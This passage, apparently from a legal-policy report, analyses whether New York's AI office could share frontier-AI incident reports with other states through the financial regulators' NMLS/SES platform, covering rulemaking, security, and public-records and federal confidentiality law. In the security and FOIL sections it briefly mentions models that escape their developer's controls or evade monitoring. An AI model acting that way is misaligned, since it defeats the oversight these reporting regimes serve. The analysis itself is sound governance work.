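- Developers might have to share their safety plans and protocols with the office. The Act defines a safety framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols", so the vocabulary fits.
- Developers might have to disclose their plans for sharing safety information, such as how they would warn other AI companies or the government about a newly discovered danger.

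Neither would give DIGIT any new power to send reports to other states. The first sentence of the section, however, lets DIGIT make rules to implement the "provisions of this article", which include the sharing clause. The rules could specify which states may receive reports, what those states must promise first and how quickly DIGIT will send a correction.

DIGIT could also use its rulemaking power to make the reports easier to share. It could require developers to mark any trade secrets in a summary, or to file a second version without them. Officials would then have less work to do identifying trade secrets before sending a summary to another state.

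A rule can't extend the Act, however. If a court decided that "other governmental entities" excluded other states, DIGIT could not include them by regulation. It could also be unclear whether DIGIT may share new documents that it requires under section 1429, since the sharing clause covers only incident reports and internal-use summaries. If DIGIT wanted to share a follow-up report on the causes of an incident, it would be wise to define that follow-up in the rule as part of the incident report.

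### Would routine sharing need a formal rule?

Before a New York agency adopts a rule, the State Administrative Procedure Act requires it to publish a notice in the State Register and let the public comment. Unless another statute sets a different period, the notice must appear at least sixty days before the agency adopts the rule, or before the first public hearing if the law requires one, according to Justia's *202* (2022). If DIGIT adopted a sharing policy that was legally a rule and skipped these steps, a developer could ask a court to block the policy.

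Justia's *102* (2020) defines a rule to include any agency statement "of general applicability that implements or applies law". It excludes statements about internal management that don't directly and significantly affect the public's rights, and policy statements that are "merely explanatory" and have no legal effect of their own. If DFS simply announced that it reads "other governmental entities" to include other states, the announcement would probably fall within the second exception.

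A policy of sending every report is harder to classify. Graffeo (2013), writing for New York's highest court in *Matter of Council of the City of N.Y. v Department of Homeless*, explained how to tell a rule from a guideline. New York City's homelessness department had announced a nine-page procedure for deciding which single adults could get emergency shelter. All intake workers had to follow it, and some of its standards decided the outcome on their own. For instance, an applicant with $2,000 in available assets had to use that money before becoming eligible. The court held that the procedure was a rule, and that the city couldn't enforce it before completing the required notice and hearing.

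Graffeo contrasted this with an earlier case in which a state agency used a numerical formula to calculate penalties. The formula was not a rule because the agency could impose a different penalty if the circumstances called for one.

The homelessness case was about the city's procedure law, but the court relied on its earlier decisions about the similar state law. *Matter of HD Servs., LLC v New York State Comptroller* applies the same test to a state body, under which a rule is a "fixed, general principle" that the agency applies without regard to other relevant facts and circumstances.

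An instruction to forward every incident report to every participating state within a day would be a fixed principle in this sense. DFS could reply that it was only managing its own documents, and that forwarding a report doesn't decide anyone's eligibility for anything. Developers would answer that sending their trade secrets to dozens of other governments affects their rights directly and significantly. It isn't clear who would win. A policy of sharing reports by default, while letting an official decide otherwise in each case, looks much more like the penalty formula, and DIGIT could probably adopt it without formal rulemaking.

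An agreement with one other state is probably not a rule either, because it doesn't apply generally. But any new requirement for developers, such as marking their trade secrets, would almost certainly be a rule.

The proposal could still work if it required formal rulemaking. If DIGIT published a notice in the first week of January 2027, it could adopt a rule in early March, a few weeks before the first summaries are likely to arrive. It would then have to file the rule with the Department of State. Rulemaking often takes longer than this minimum schedule, especially when companies object, but a sharing arrangement that depended on a regulation would still need no new legislation.

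DIGIT has a good reason to use the formal process even if the law doesn't require it. In the homelessness case, the city could go back and hold its hearing. If a court decided that DIGIT should have made a rule first, it could stop future transfers, but officials in other states would already have read the reports they had received.

### Could California and Illinois send reports back?

California and Illinois also collect incident reports and internal-use summaries from AI companies, so the three states could in principle exchange them, but California's and Illinois's laws make this harder than New York's does.

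Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), incident reports and internal-use summaries both go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The sharing clause, which the legal research site CounselStack reproduces, lets that office or the state's attorney general send incident reports and reports from whistleblowers at AI companies to "the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government, or appropriate state agencies". The clause doesn't mention internal-use summaries.

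Illinois has the newest of the three laws. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to ISACo's *Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Legislation* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, developers report incidents to the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. They send internal-use summaries to the emergency management agency. The act's sharing clause closely follows California's.

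| | New York | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | DIGIT, in DFS | Office of Emergency Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Who receives internal-use summaries | DIGIT | Office of Emergency Services | Emergency management agency |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who else may see incident reports | "Other governmental entities" | Legislature, governor, federal government, "appropriate state agencies" | General Assembly, governor, federal government, "appropriate State agencies" |
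| Does the clause cover internal-use summaries? | Yes | No | No |
| Risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and so on | Office may consider them | Officials must "strongly consider" them | Officials must "strongly consider" them |

In California's list, "state agencies" probably means California's own agencies, because the words follow the legislature and the governor, which are both California's. The phrase could conceivably mean the agencies of any state. The Illinois Act is even clearer because it uses "State", capitalized, to mean Illinois itself, as when it makes the regulation of frontier models "an exclusive power and function of the State".

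Neither law expressly forbids sending a report to New York. But courts often treat a list of permitted recipients as complete, and a cautious California or Illinois official would probably want clearer authority. A report might still reach New York through the governor or a federal agency. Internal-use summaries would be harder to obtain, because the sharing clauses don't cover them and both laws restrict access to staff with a specific need to know.

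Illinois's Act also bears on what New York's phrase means. Its section on company registration closely follows New York's and requires each large developer to name a contact for inquiries from the agency "or other governmental entities". But its provision on sharing reports uses California's list. It would be odd for one Act to use both expressions if they meant the same thing. This is only weak evidence of what New York's legislators meant a few months earlier.

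Reports would therefore flow mostly out of New York. New York would lose little by receiving few incident reports in return. All three states define a critical safety incident in the same way, so a developer that has to report one to California will usually have to report it to New York as well, and sooner. California could gain more, because it gives developers fifteen days from discovering an incident to report it. If New York immediately forwarded a 72-hour report, California might learn of the incident twelve days before its own deadline.

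New York's summaries could also be more frequent than California's. In New York and Illinois, a developer needs the state's agreement to depart from the three-month schedule, but in California it only has to specify a reasonable alternative in writing.

New York will be able to learn something from California's annual report on the incidents that state has reviewed. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the legislature as the recipient and 1 January 2027 as the due date for the first report. But the information must be anonymised and aggregated, so New York could not use it to follow up a particular incident.

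### A permission that New York need not use

New York's clause matters more than the other two for states with no reporting law of their own, but it doesn't entitle them to reports. DIGIT "may" transmit a report but doesn't have to. It is only required to consider sending reports to New York's own attorney general, "as appropriate", and it can decide not to send them.

Another state can ask for a report, but the Act gives it no power to compel disclosure or set a deadline. If DIGIT shared reports for a year and then stopped because a new superintendent opposed sharing them, the other state would have no remedy under the Act. A written agreement would make the arrangement more stable, although DFS would probably reserve the right to withhold any particular report.

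On the better reading of the Act, DIGIT can send a report to another state without new legislation in New York, though DFS would still have to choose to do so.

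## The financial regulators' platform as a channel

New York needs a secure way to send reports to other states. The platform in Narayan's proposal is unnamed but is probably NMLS, through which mortgage lenders, payment companies and other financial firms apply for state licences, or the linked State Examination System (SES), which state regulators use to examine the firms they license. CSBS operates both, having added SES to NMLS in 2020. The platform could be a different one, because DFS also supervises insurers, and insurance regulators have their own shared systems.

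SES is the closer match because it already holds confidential documents that one state's regulator has gathered about a company and another state's may want to read. The licensing side of NMLS mostly holds standard forms that companies and individuals fill in themselves.

### What the platform does today

CSBS's members are the financial regulators of all 50 states, the District of Columbia, Guam, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. CSBS runs NMLS through a non-profit subsidiary, the State Regulatory Registry (SRR). A board of eight state regulators directs SRR, according to the Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Report on the 2025 Operations of the State Regulatory Registry LLC*. SRR also developed and operates SES, as CSBS's *State Financial Regulators Launch Nationwide Technology Platform to Examine Fintechs* explains. State officials therefore govern the platform, but a private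 organisation holds the data.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, owns one part of the system, the registry of loan officers who work for banks and similar institutions. It contracts with CSBS to maintain that registry, according to the CFPB's *Nationwide Mortgage Licensing System & Registry Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026).

The figures in the table come mainly from CSBS's *Annual Report 2025* and from the list of agencies in CSBS's *State Examination System*.

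| | NMLS licensing records | SES |
|---|---|---|
| Began | 2008 | 2020 |
| Main use | Applying for, changing, renewing and giving up financial licences | Examining and investigating licensed companies; tracking complaints about them |
| State users | 67 state and territorial regulators | 51 state agencies |
| Volume | More than 550,000 licensed or registered individuals and 34,700 state-licensed companies | Nearly 9,000 examinations and other supervisory activities, and 8,700 complaints, since it began |
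| Sensitive contents | Social Security numbers, criminal histories, confidential financial reports | Examination reports, companies' responses, documents that regulators have requested |

If DIGIT received forty internal-use summaries a year, a platform of this size could easily handle them. But their subject would be unlike anything else in the system. In both 2023 and 2024, mortgage companies accounted for more than three-quarters of the examinations in SES. The rest were of consumer lenders, debt businesses and money services businesses, which handle payments for customers.

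DFS already uses SES, so it could presumably open accounts for DIGIT's staff without bringing a new agency into the system. The financial regulators of California and Illinois are also listed as users, but no agency from Montana, Wisconsin or Wyoming is. To share the reports nationwide, New York would need another way to reach those three states.

### Who can see what, and how safe it is

Regulators already share a good deal of confidential material on the platform. For example, money services businesses file financial reports through NMLS, and NMLS's *MSB Call Report Information Sharing* describes all the data in those reports as confidential but available to every state regulator.

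Sharing in SES has broadened over time. When the system launched nationwide in March 2020, an agency had to request access to another state's examination. The other agency could approve or reject the request, and could later withdraw access, according to CSBS's *SES Release Notes* (2020). An agency with access could open only the final report and the company's response. Mortgage Banker Magazine (2020) likewise reported that states did not share company documents or data about individual consumers.

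CSBS later let agencies with "detailed level access", the fuller of two levels, see documents within an information request (a regulator's request to a company for material). Its current list of SES features also includes "automatic approval for detail level access to other agencies' exams". Automatic approval makes sense for mortgage supervision, where dozens of states may regulate the same lender and benefit from reading each other's work. It is less suitable for AI reports, because New York may want to choose who reads them.

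The CFPB's assessment is the fullest public account of the platform's security, although it concentrates on the federal registry and does not cover SES. Users with access to non-public information need a password and must sign a user agreement. Agency officials who can see many loan officers' records must also pass a second login check. Each person's role determines what they can open, and the system encrypts data in transit. Audit logs record who is logged on, which records each person views and who uploads documents. An independent assessor reviews the federal registry's security every year. The public website that shows loan officers' licence histories is physically separate from the registry, to prevent accidental disclosure of private information there.

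The Virginia State Corporation Commission reported that SRR audits its cybersecurity risks annually and had no material security or privacy problems with NMLS in 2025. But this is only one year's report, and the commission isn't fully independent of SRR. Its Bureau of Financial Institutions, which prepared the report, uses NMLS, and CSBS, which owns SRR, lists the bureau's commissioner as a non-voting chair emeritus on its board.

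A clean record with mortgage data is also weak evidence that the platform could protect AI reports, which might attract different attackers. A foreign intelligence service or a rival company might want an account of how an unreleased model got past its developer's controls, and either could put far more effort into a break-in than identity thieves looking for Social Security numbers. Each agency with access to a report also gives attackers another set of accounts to try. DFS would be wise to commission a security review of SES for this use before uploading anything.

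### Following one report

Suppose a developer reports an incident to New York in spring 2027, and DIGIT wants officials in Ohio and a few other states to read the report.

The developer would file the report with DIGIT and would not need an account on the financial regulators' platform. DIGIT would then review the report, decide which states should see it and remove anything those states should not see. Filing and review would both take place in New York, so CSBS and the other states would not have to agree to anything yet. DIGIT would need to make its redactions on its own computers, because CSBS still lists document editing as a future goal for SES.

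Developers could in principle file directly in SES, which has had two-way messaging between agencies and companies since 2025, but their reports would be on a shared system before anyone at DIGIT had read them. SES is also not open to the public, who must be able to report incidents too.

#### Uploading it

SES isn't ready to carry AI safety reports. It stores documents under a "supervisory activity", such as an examination or investigation of a particular company. The State of Maine's *State Examination System (SES)* describes these activities as concerning "state licensed companies". The RAISE Act requires large AI developers to register with New York but doesn't make them financial licensees, and the incident reports they file are not examinations.

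DFS could try to make the report fit. According to the 2020 release notes, an agency can add a company to SES in order to examine or investigate it. DFS might therefore add the developer, open an investigation and upload the incident report as the investigation's final report. This might need no new software, but it has two serious drawbacks:

- Developers would appear in a national system as being under investigation, even if they had only filed a routine summary. They would have good reason to object.
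- The normal SES process sends the final report to the company. That does no harm if the company wrote it, but members of the public can also report incidents to DIGIT. If an employee had reported their employer, the process could reveal the complaint to the employer.

A separate type of record for AI reports would avoid both problems. CSBS would have to agree to build it, and DFS would have to specify what it should contain.

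#### Choosing who can open it

Automatic approval would cause the most trouble at this step. DIGIT may want to send a report to Ohio but not to Texas, or withhold it from a state that hasn't promised to keep it secret. But if any agency on SES can get detailed access automatically, uploading a report there is close to sending it to every agency on the system. DIGIT would then struggle to show that it had considered each recipient or taken the reasonable precautions that the RAISE Act requires for access to internal-use summaries.

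CSBS's description of the feature doesn't mention a way for agencies to exempt a record from automatic approval. If no exemption exists, CSBS would need to add one. The manual approval used in 2020 would suit DIGIT much better. The software once worked that way, so restoring manual approval for one type of record may be fairly easy. CSBS might want to consult its other members first, since some may dislike an exception to open access that benefits only New York.

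DIGIT would also need to control access within each agency. A mortgage examiner in Ohio has no reason to read a report about loss of control over an AI model just because their agency uses SES. The platform already assigns permissions by role, so CSBS could create a role for AI reports, and each receiving agency could assign it to one or two named officials.

#### Telling the other states

Regulators don't usually need another state's examination report within hours, so they can look for it themselves. But an incident report may be urgent. The 2020 release notes describe notifications about assignments and other tasks, but not an alert that another state has posted something new. CSBS could add such an alert. Until then, DIGIT could email its contacts in each state to say that a report was waiting, without describing it.

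DIGIT could send the email at almost no cost and without anyone's permission, but this would work only if it kept an up-to-date contact list. It would also have to send another message for each correction.

#### Reading it

The official in Ohio would log in and open the report, and the platform should record the access. That log would be valuable to DIGIT if a report leaked. But SRR operates the system, so DFS should make sure in advance that it can see the log.

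The log doesn't show what happens to a report after someone downloads it. Under the 2020 rules, agencies with detailed access could download the final report, and neither CSBS nor DIGIT would control a copy on Ohio's own network. A read-only setting for AI reports would reduce this risk, although a reader could still photograph the screen. DIGIT should also ask how long the platform keeps its own copy. In 2020 the retention period for SES records was six years, according to Mortgage Banker Magazine, and New York might want to delete some AI reports much sooner.

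### Getting CSBS to agree

Most of the changes depend on CSBS, and probably on SRR's board. New York has some influence at CSBS. DFS is an established member, and its former superintendent, Adrienne Harris, was on the board until 2025. CSBS also changes SES in response to its users. It made one set of updates after state officials requested them at a meeting it hosted, and in 2025 it added a workflow for examiners of money services businesses.

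Cost is the most likely obstacle. CSBS would have to build and secure a new function for perhaps a few dozen documents a year, on a subject outside its members' normal work. Financial firms and individuals pay processing fees to use NMLS, and they might ask why they should pay for AI oversight too. The fees are already a delicate subject. In 2024 CSBS completed the first increase since the system launched in 2008, according to its *2024 Annual Report*. DFS could offer to cover the cost, perhaps with the fees that the RAISE Act lets it collect from large AI developers.

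The work would also take time. CSBS is partway through a six-phase rebuild of NMLS. It released the first phase in July 2024 and the third in August 2026, and it aims to release the fourth in 2028, according to CSBS's *NMLS Modernization*. Adding a new type of record to SES would be a much smaller job and might not have to wait for the rebuild, but it would still compete for staff and money. The new record type is unlikely to be ready by the end of March 2027, when New York expects the first internal-use summaries. To share those through SES, DFS would probably have to use the investigation workaround.

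DFS would also need contract terms that permit a use unrelated to financial regulation. NMLS has separate user agreements for state agencies, federal agencies, companies and others, and SRR would have to amend the one for state agencies if it doesn't already permit such a use.

A less obvious legal problem is that the RAISE Act lets DIGIT transmit reports to "other governmental entities", and SRR is a private non-profit. A developer could argue that by putting a report on SRR's system, DIGIT had sent it to a body the Act doesn't mention. DFS could reasonably answer that SRR would merely be storing the report, as a commercial cloud company might. That answer would be stronger if the contract said that SRR holds AI reports only on behalf of DFS and barred SRR's staff from reading them except when necessary for maintenance.

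The CFPB, a federal agency, might also want to review the new function if it used the same infrastructure as NMLS. The agency has authorised NMLS, together with the CFPB's own registry, to operate under federal security rules. The White House opposes much state regulation of AI, so New York would have good reason to keep AI reports technically separate from the federal registry.

### The readers are in the wrong agencies

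Even if CSBS made all these changes, the report for Ohio would go to the state's Division of Financial Institutions, which has no obvious responsibility for dangerous AI models.

The mismatch exists even in the two states with laws like New York's. California's SES user is the Department of Financial Protection and Innovation, and Illinois's is the Department of Financial and Professional Regulation, but neither department receives its state's AI reports. Other states may have no AI office, so someone, probably the governor, would first have to decide whether the attorney general, the emergency managers or the state's technology department should receive the reports.

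A few SES users have responsibilities beyond banking, including Minnesota's Department of Commerce and one of South Carolina's two users, the Department of Consumer Affairs. But these agencies are on SES because they supervise financial companies, and their examiners are no better prepared than Ohio's to judge a report about an AI model.

#### Give the AI offices accounts

The most direct remedy is for CSBS to open accounts for the right officials in each state. SES already lets a company add a consultant or law firm as a "third-party" user, according to the 2020 release notes. That user can open only the activities the company has added them to, and loses access to an activity when it closes. CSBS could adapt this role for an emergency-management official, with DIGIT controlling access instead of a company.

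CSBS has also made a formal agreement with an agency outside its membership. In April 2024, CSBS and state regulators signed a memorandum with the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The memorandum set out how they would share information about nonbank mortgage companies. This precedent only modestly supports the AI plan, because the housing agency is itself a financial regulator and the information covered companies that both sides already oversaw.

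New accounts would create continuing work. CSBS would have to verify each new user, write terms for a new class of agency and prevent emergency officials from accessing mortgage records. Someone would also have to close accounts when officials changed jobs. SES administrators are asked to check their agency's user list every month, which would be a nuisance for an office that might receive one incident report in several years.

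There is also a legal drawback. The U.S. Code section *Confidentiality of information* protects material in NMLS when regulators with "mortgage or financial services industry oversight authority" share it. An emergency-management agency would not normally have that authority.

#### Let the financial regulator pass it on

Alternatively, Ohio's financial regulator could open the report and forward it to the right office. This would need little new software and no new accounts, so New York could try it soonest. It would work best if each state named one person at its financial regulator to receive the reports and one at another agency to act on them.

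The financial regulator would have to download the report and send it by some other means to the officials who could use it, and the platform would no longer record who read it. A report could also sit unread for days if the only person with access, a bank examiner, were away. That delay would matter little for a quarterly summary but could matter a great deal after an incident. The financial regulator would also need authority under its own state's law to pass the report on.

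Alternatively, the financial regulator could add an official from the AI or emergency office to its own list of users. The official could read the report on the platform, and the audit log would stay intact. However, an agency's SES users are expected to work for that agency, so this could breach the user agreement. Adding the official might also expose confidential examinations of financial companies to someone with no right to see them, unless CSBS had created a restricted role.

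#### Build a separate space

CSBS could also run a separate system for AI reports, with its own users and access rules. It has some experience keeping systems separate, as with its public website and the federal registry. This option would solve the technical problems most completely. DIGIT could choose who reads the reports, emergency officials could have ordinary accounts, and incident reports would not have to be treated as mortgage examinations.

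It would also be the slowest and most expensive choice. Much of the appeal of Narayan's idea is that the channel already exists, but here New York would be hiring CSBS to build a new system. A company that specialises in secure document sharing might do that more cheaply.

Passing reports on through financial regulators seems the most practical of these choices for the first year or two, provided that CSBS can switch off automatic approval for the reports. There will be few of them, and a handful of interested states could test the arrangement before CSBS spent money on new accounts. New York would do better to begin with quarterly summaries without the most sensitive details. If a forwarded summary arrived late or went to the wrong person, the states could correct the process before they had to rely on it in an emergency.

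## Whether the reports would stay confidential in another state

The platform's logins and permissions would control who can open a report. The law determines whether an official who has opened it must give a copy to a journalist or a court, and the answer can change once the report leaves New York.

### What New York's law protects

Section 1422 of the RAISE Act exempts the reports from FOIL both when DIGIT holds them (subdivision 6) and when DIGIT sends them to another governmental entity (subdivision 5). DIGIT could therefore refuse a journalist's request for an incident report, and so could New York's attorney general if DIGIT had passed the report on.

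An exemption from FOIL allows an agency to withhold records but doesn't require it to. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. Public Officers Law Section 87*, an agency "may deny access" to records that another statute exempts. Some New York laws are stricter. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. Economic Development Law Section 194* (2014), for example, trade secrets that companies submit when they apply for state assistance "shall be confidential and exempt from public disclosure". The RAISE Act exempts incident reports but doesn't require DIGIT to keep them confidential. The legislature clearly didn't expect DIGIT to publish them, though, because DIGIT's annual reports, required from January 2028, may include only anonymised and aggregated information about incidents.

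For internal-use summaries, DIGIT must also take "all reasonable precautions" to limit access to "only personnel authorized to know the information" and to prevent unauthorised access. This duty applies to "any reports related to internal use of frontier models", so it may also cover an incident report if the incident involved a model used inside the company.

### Who is "authorized to know"?

The Act doesn't specify whose personnel it means or who authorises them. If only DIGIT's staff could qualify, DIGIT could never use its express permission to send summaries to other governmental entities. Courts try to give every part of a statute some effect, so "personnel" probably includes officials who work for a recipient. DIGIT would presumably decide which of them to authorise, because it has the duty to limit access.

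Nationwide sharing could satisfy this duty if DIGIT approved particular people. If it approved two named officials in each of the other 49 states, 98 people outside New York could read a summary. That is a lot of readers for a confidential document, but each could have a reason to see it. Letting every financial examiner with a login open the summaries would be much harder to defend.

DIGIT probably also has to consider the recipient's public-records law. If that law requires an agency to give a copy to anyone who asks, limiting the number of logins does little to limit access. The sharing clause doesn't require DIGIT to get a promise of secrecy before sending anything, but for summaries the duty to take precautions may have much the same effect. The Act requires only reasonable precautions, so a leak in another state wouldn't prove that DIGIT had broken the law, but DIGIT might break it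 by sending a summary without asking whether the recipient could keep it secret.

### Two drafting problems

The FOIL exemptions cover incident reports more clearly than summaries. Subdivision 5 lets DIGIT transmit both "reports" and "summaries", but the exemption at the end of the same paragraph covers only "any report" that DIGIT transmits. On a strict reading, this exemption wouldn't protect a summary that DIGIT sent to the attorney general.

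A court would probably conclude that a summary is a kind of report, because the Act uses the word "report" loosely. The paragraph on staff access uses "reports" for documents about internal use, and subdivision 6 mentions "a report of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use".

Subdivision 6 has a different problem. It exempts reports of internal-use assessments "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but the duty to send summaries is in section 1422. Section 1421, in Public.Law's text, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, but doesn't require them to send the state anything in confidence. Read literally, the exemption might cover nothing. New York's drafters may have made the mistake when they adapted California's law.

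The existing wording can be made to work. Section 1421 requires a large developer's safety framework to describe how the company assesses catastrophic risk from internal use. An assessment that follows the framework is arguably "pursuant to" section 1421, and a summary is a report of that assessment. This reading would not cover an assessment the company made outside its framework, perhaps in a hurry after an accident. A court could avoid that gap by treating "1421" as an obvious error for "1422".

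If these arguments failed, FOIL's general exemptions would still protect the most sensitive parts of a summary. An agency can withhold trade secrets, and other commercial information whose release would substantially injure a company's competitive position. It can withhold information whose release could endanger someone's life or safety. It can also withhold information whose release would jeopardise the IT security of an agency or of "an entity that has shared information with an agency", which could include an AI developer.

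But an agency must give a "particularized and specific justification" to rely on these exemptions, and it can't withhold a document just because of its type. Judges sometimes check the documents themselves. When New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority withheld records on trade-secret, safety and other grounds, the New York Supreme Court (a trial court) ordered it to give them to the judge to inspect privately, with a log identifying each one. Agencies have also used the trade-secret exemption for software. In *Matter of Rayner v New York State Dept. of Corr*, the state prison department refused to release the formulas behind COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool, partly because they were the vendor's trade secrets.

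A description of how a model evaded its developer's monitoring would probably qualify for one of these exemptions, but a statement that the company had assessed its newest model and found the risk acceptable probably wouldn't. DIGIT can't fix this by regulation, because FOIL exempts material protected by other law only when that law is a state or federal statute. The legislature could fix both problems by adding a few words to the proposed second version of the Act that StateScoop describes.

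### A journalist's request in Florida

New York's exemptions apply to requests under "article six of the public officers law", the state's Freedom of Information Law (FOIL), which doesn't bind agencies in other states. A Florida agency that receives a request for a document applies Florida's public-records law, and New York's legislature can't add an exemption to that law.

Florida is a hard test for the proposal because its constitution gives everyone a right to inspect public records, and the state has no frontier AI law that might exempt the reports. FSU College of Law's *Current Legal Landscape* reports that the 2026 legislative session produced no comprehensive AI statute. A broad AI bill passed the state Senate but failed in the House. It dealt with matters such as children's use of companion chatbots, according to the college's *AI Governance*.

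Suppose DIGIT shares an incident report with Florida's financial regulator in spring 2027, and a journalist asks the regulator for a copy.

#### Is it a public record?

Florida's definition of a public record includes any document that an agency lawfully makes or receives as part of its official work, even if a company wrote it.

The regulator might argue that it never received the report, because an official only read it on a screen and the file stayed on a system that CSBS runs. A Florida appeal court rejected a very similar argument in *National Collegiate Athletic Ass'n v. Associated Press* (Padovano, 2009). The NCAA, which governs American college sports, had penalised Florida State University after staff gave students improper help with their academic work. The university's lawyers needed the transcript of the NCAA's hearing to prepare an appeal. The NCAA put it on a secure website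 and gave the lawyers a password after they signed a confidentiality agreement. The site let users view documents but not save or print them, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *NCAA documents public, Florida court rules*.

News organisations sued and won. Padovano, writing for the court, held that an official can receive a document by examining it on a remote computer, because otherwise anyone could easily get around the law. The confidentiality agreement made no difference, because the right to see public records belongs to the public and "cannot be bargained away by a representative of the government".

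A read-only platform that stops officials from downloading a report may prevent careless copying, but it wouldn't take the report outside Florida's records law. The court also held that the law applies to anyone who has custody of a public record, including a private organisation. The journalist might therefore demand the report from SRR, the CSBS subsidiary that runs the platform, although a Florida court might have trouble enforcing an order against an organisation based elsewhere.

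The decision leaves the regulator one argument. The university's lawyers had used the transcript in their work, and Padovano suggested that the result might differ if someone merely viewed a document unrelated to their official duties. An AI report might not become a Florida public record, then, if a mortgage examiner opened it, saw that it had nothing to do with mortgages and closed it. But New York would be sharing the report so that Florida could use it, and the argument would fail if Florida did.

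#### Does an exemption apply?

The most promising exemption is for trade secrets. Under the Florida statute, as published by the Florida Senate, a trade secret held by any agency is "confidential and exempt". The exemption was due to expire on 2 October 2026, but the legislature removed the expiry date, according to the Florida Senate's *SB 7026*. *Senate Bill 7026 (2026)*, a page by the law firm Becker, describes a trade secret as information that has economic value because it isn't public and that its owner tries to keep secret.

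Details of how a developer trained a model or secured its weights could easily meet this definition. But an incident report can be very short and need not include technical details. The date on which a model injured someone is not a trade secret. It isn't valuable in the way a secret formula is, even though the company might lose customers if the public learned of the injury. The company also couldn't protect the whole report by stamping it "confidential." Padovano quoted an earlier Florida decision that a private party can't make records exempt that way.

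The regulator's lawyers would look for other exemptions, especially one for security information. If it was unclear whether the law applied, a Florida court would lean towards disclosure. The journalist would probably get the incident report, perhaps with a few lines blacked out. An internal-use summary might have much more removed, because it is more likely to contain technical details.

Other states' laws differ, and some may protect documents that another government supplied in confidence. But DIGIT would have to worry about the most open state on its list, because if that state released a report, keeping it secret in the others would do little good. Florida's constitution gives the right of access to "every person", so a rival AI company could ask for the report.

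### Would federal law protect reports on the platform?

One federal law might defeat the Florida journalist's request. The Secure and Fair Enforcement for Mortgage Licensing Act of 2008, or SAFE Act, has a section on confidentiality, 12 U.S.C. 5111. According to GovInfo's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, it does the following for material in NMLS:

- Any privilege or legal requirement of confidentiality that applied to the material continues to apply after someone provides it to the system.
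- Financial regulators can share the material without losing that protection.
- Protected material is not subject to public-records laws, or to subpoena, discovery or use as evidence in private lawsuits.
- If a state's records law gives less protection, the federal rule overrides it.

Uploading AI reports to NMLS would deliver them securely, but the reports probably wouldn't qualify for the platform's legal confidentiality protections. If they did, New York's confidentiality rules could still apply to a report in Florida and override Florida's records law, without any state legislature having to act. That would be the best legal reason to use a financial regulators' platform.

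#### Is the report in the right system?

The SAFE Act protects material provided to NMLS, which GovInfo's text of the Act defines as "a mortgage licensing system" for licensing and registering loan originators, the people who arrange home loans. SES, the examination system that would suit AI reports better in practice, launched twelve years after the Act, and the definition doesn't mention it. CSBS might argue that SES is part of NMLS because the two are linked. That argument seems reasonable for an examination of a mortgage lender but is strained for a report about an AI model.

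#### Is there a confidentiality requirement to preserve?

The federal section preserves an existing "requirement" of confidentiality or an existing privilege, but doesn't create either. New York's FOIL exemption allows DIGIT to refuse a request but doesn't require it to, so a court might find that an incident report carries no confidentiality requirement for the section to preserve. DIGIT could reply that a law exempting a document from disclosure is still a law "regarding" confidentiality, but the word "requirement" makes that argument difficult.

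Summaries would have a stronger claim than incident reports under federal law, because the duty to limit staff access is plainly a requirement. Their FOIL exemption is less certain, however, because of the two drafting problems.

#### Does the company need a financial licence?

AI developers don't need a financial licence to build models, but the SAFE Act's confidentiality section doesn't expressly require the material to concern a licensed company. It covers "any information or material provided to" the system, and a DFS lawyer could argue that "any" includes a report about an AI model.

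The rest of the law makes this reading doubtful. When Congress widened the section in 2015, it extended sharing from officials who oversee the mortgage industry to those who oversee the "mortgage or financial services industry", so it evidently had financial companies in mind. The next section, 12 U.S.C. 5112, protects state officials and the organisation running NMLS from claims for damages over information that they handle in good faith. But this protection covers only information about people or companies that are licensed or registered through NMLS, or have applied to be, and only in industries that were using the system for this purpose on 24 May 2018. It does not cover AI developers as such, and CSBS might reasonably hesitate to store their secrets without it.

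The broad reading would also have strange results. A state could upload a police file to a mortgage licensing system, share it with financial regulators elsewhere, and claim that the public-records laws of those regulators' states no longer applied to it. A court would want clearer evidence that Congress intended this. In the Florida case, the NCAA similarly argued that a federal statute on student records protected its transcript. The court disagreed because the transcript was about misconduct in the athletics department and concerned students only tangentially.

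A developer that also owned a licensed payments company would have a slightly better argument, but its AI reports would still be unrelated to the licence.

#### Who could receive it?

Even if AI reports qualified, the permission to share them without losing protection covers only financial regulators, not emergency managers or state technology offices.

This undermines the most practical arrangement for the platform, in which each state's financial regulator would pass reports on to an office that could use them. A developer could argue that a report lost its federal protection when it left the financial regulator. The state might answer that the original confidentiality requirement still applied, because under the federal section it continues after the material enters the system. But DIGIT couldn't get the report back, so it wouldn't want to depend on an untested argument.

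Congress could extend the section to AI reports and to the officials who handle them. That would be new legislation, though.

### Subpoenas

A public-records exemption doesn't normally stop a court from ordering someone to produce a document, and section 1422 contains no protection against subpoenas. If a model injured someone, the victim could sue the developer and subpoena the incident report from DIGIT. If DIGIT had shared the report with an agency in another state, the victim could subpoena that agency instead.

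The victim would usually demand the report from the developer first, so sharing wouldn't always reveal anything new. Sharing would matter more if the developer had lost its copy, or if an agency in another state had added its own notes. A judge can also let the parties use a document without making it public. But DIGIT might not know about a subpoena in Florida until the agency there had complied.

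The SAFE Act would block subpoenas in private lawsuits if it applied, but it doesn't clearly protect material sought in a criminal investigation or a government lawsuit. Those cases are realistic, since California is already suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident.

### What a confidentiality agreement could do

As the NCAA case shows, a confidentiality agreement between DIGIT and another state can't create an exemption that the state's law doesn't contain. It could still reduce the risk in several ways:

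- The recipient could promise to tell DIGIT about any records request or subpoena before responding, so that DIGIT or the developer had time to object in court.
- It could name the officials who may read the reports and forbid them to forward anything without permission. Florida's trade-secret statute lets an agency disclose a secret to officials in other governmental entities who need it for their work. An agreement could commit Florida not to use that permission.
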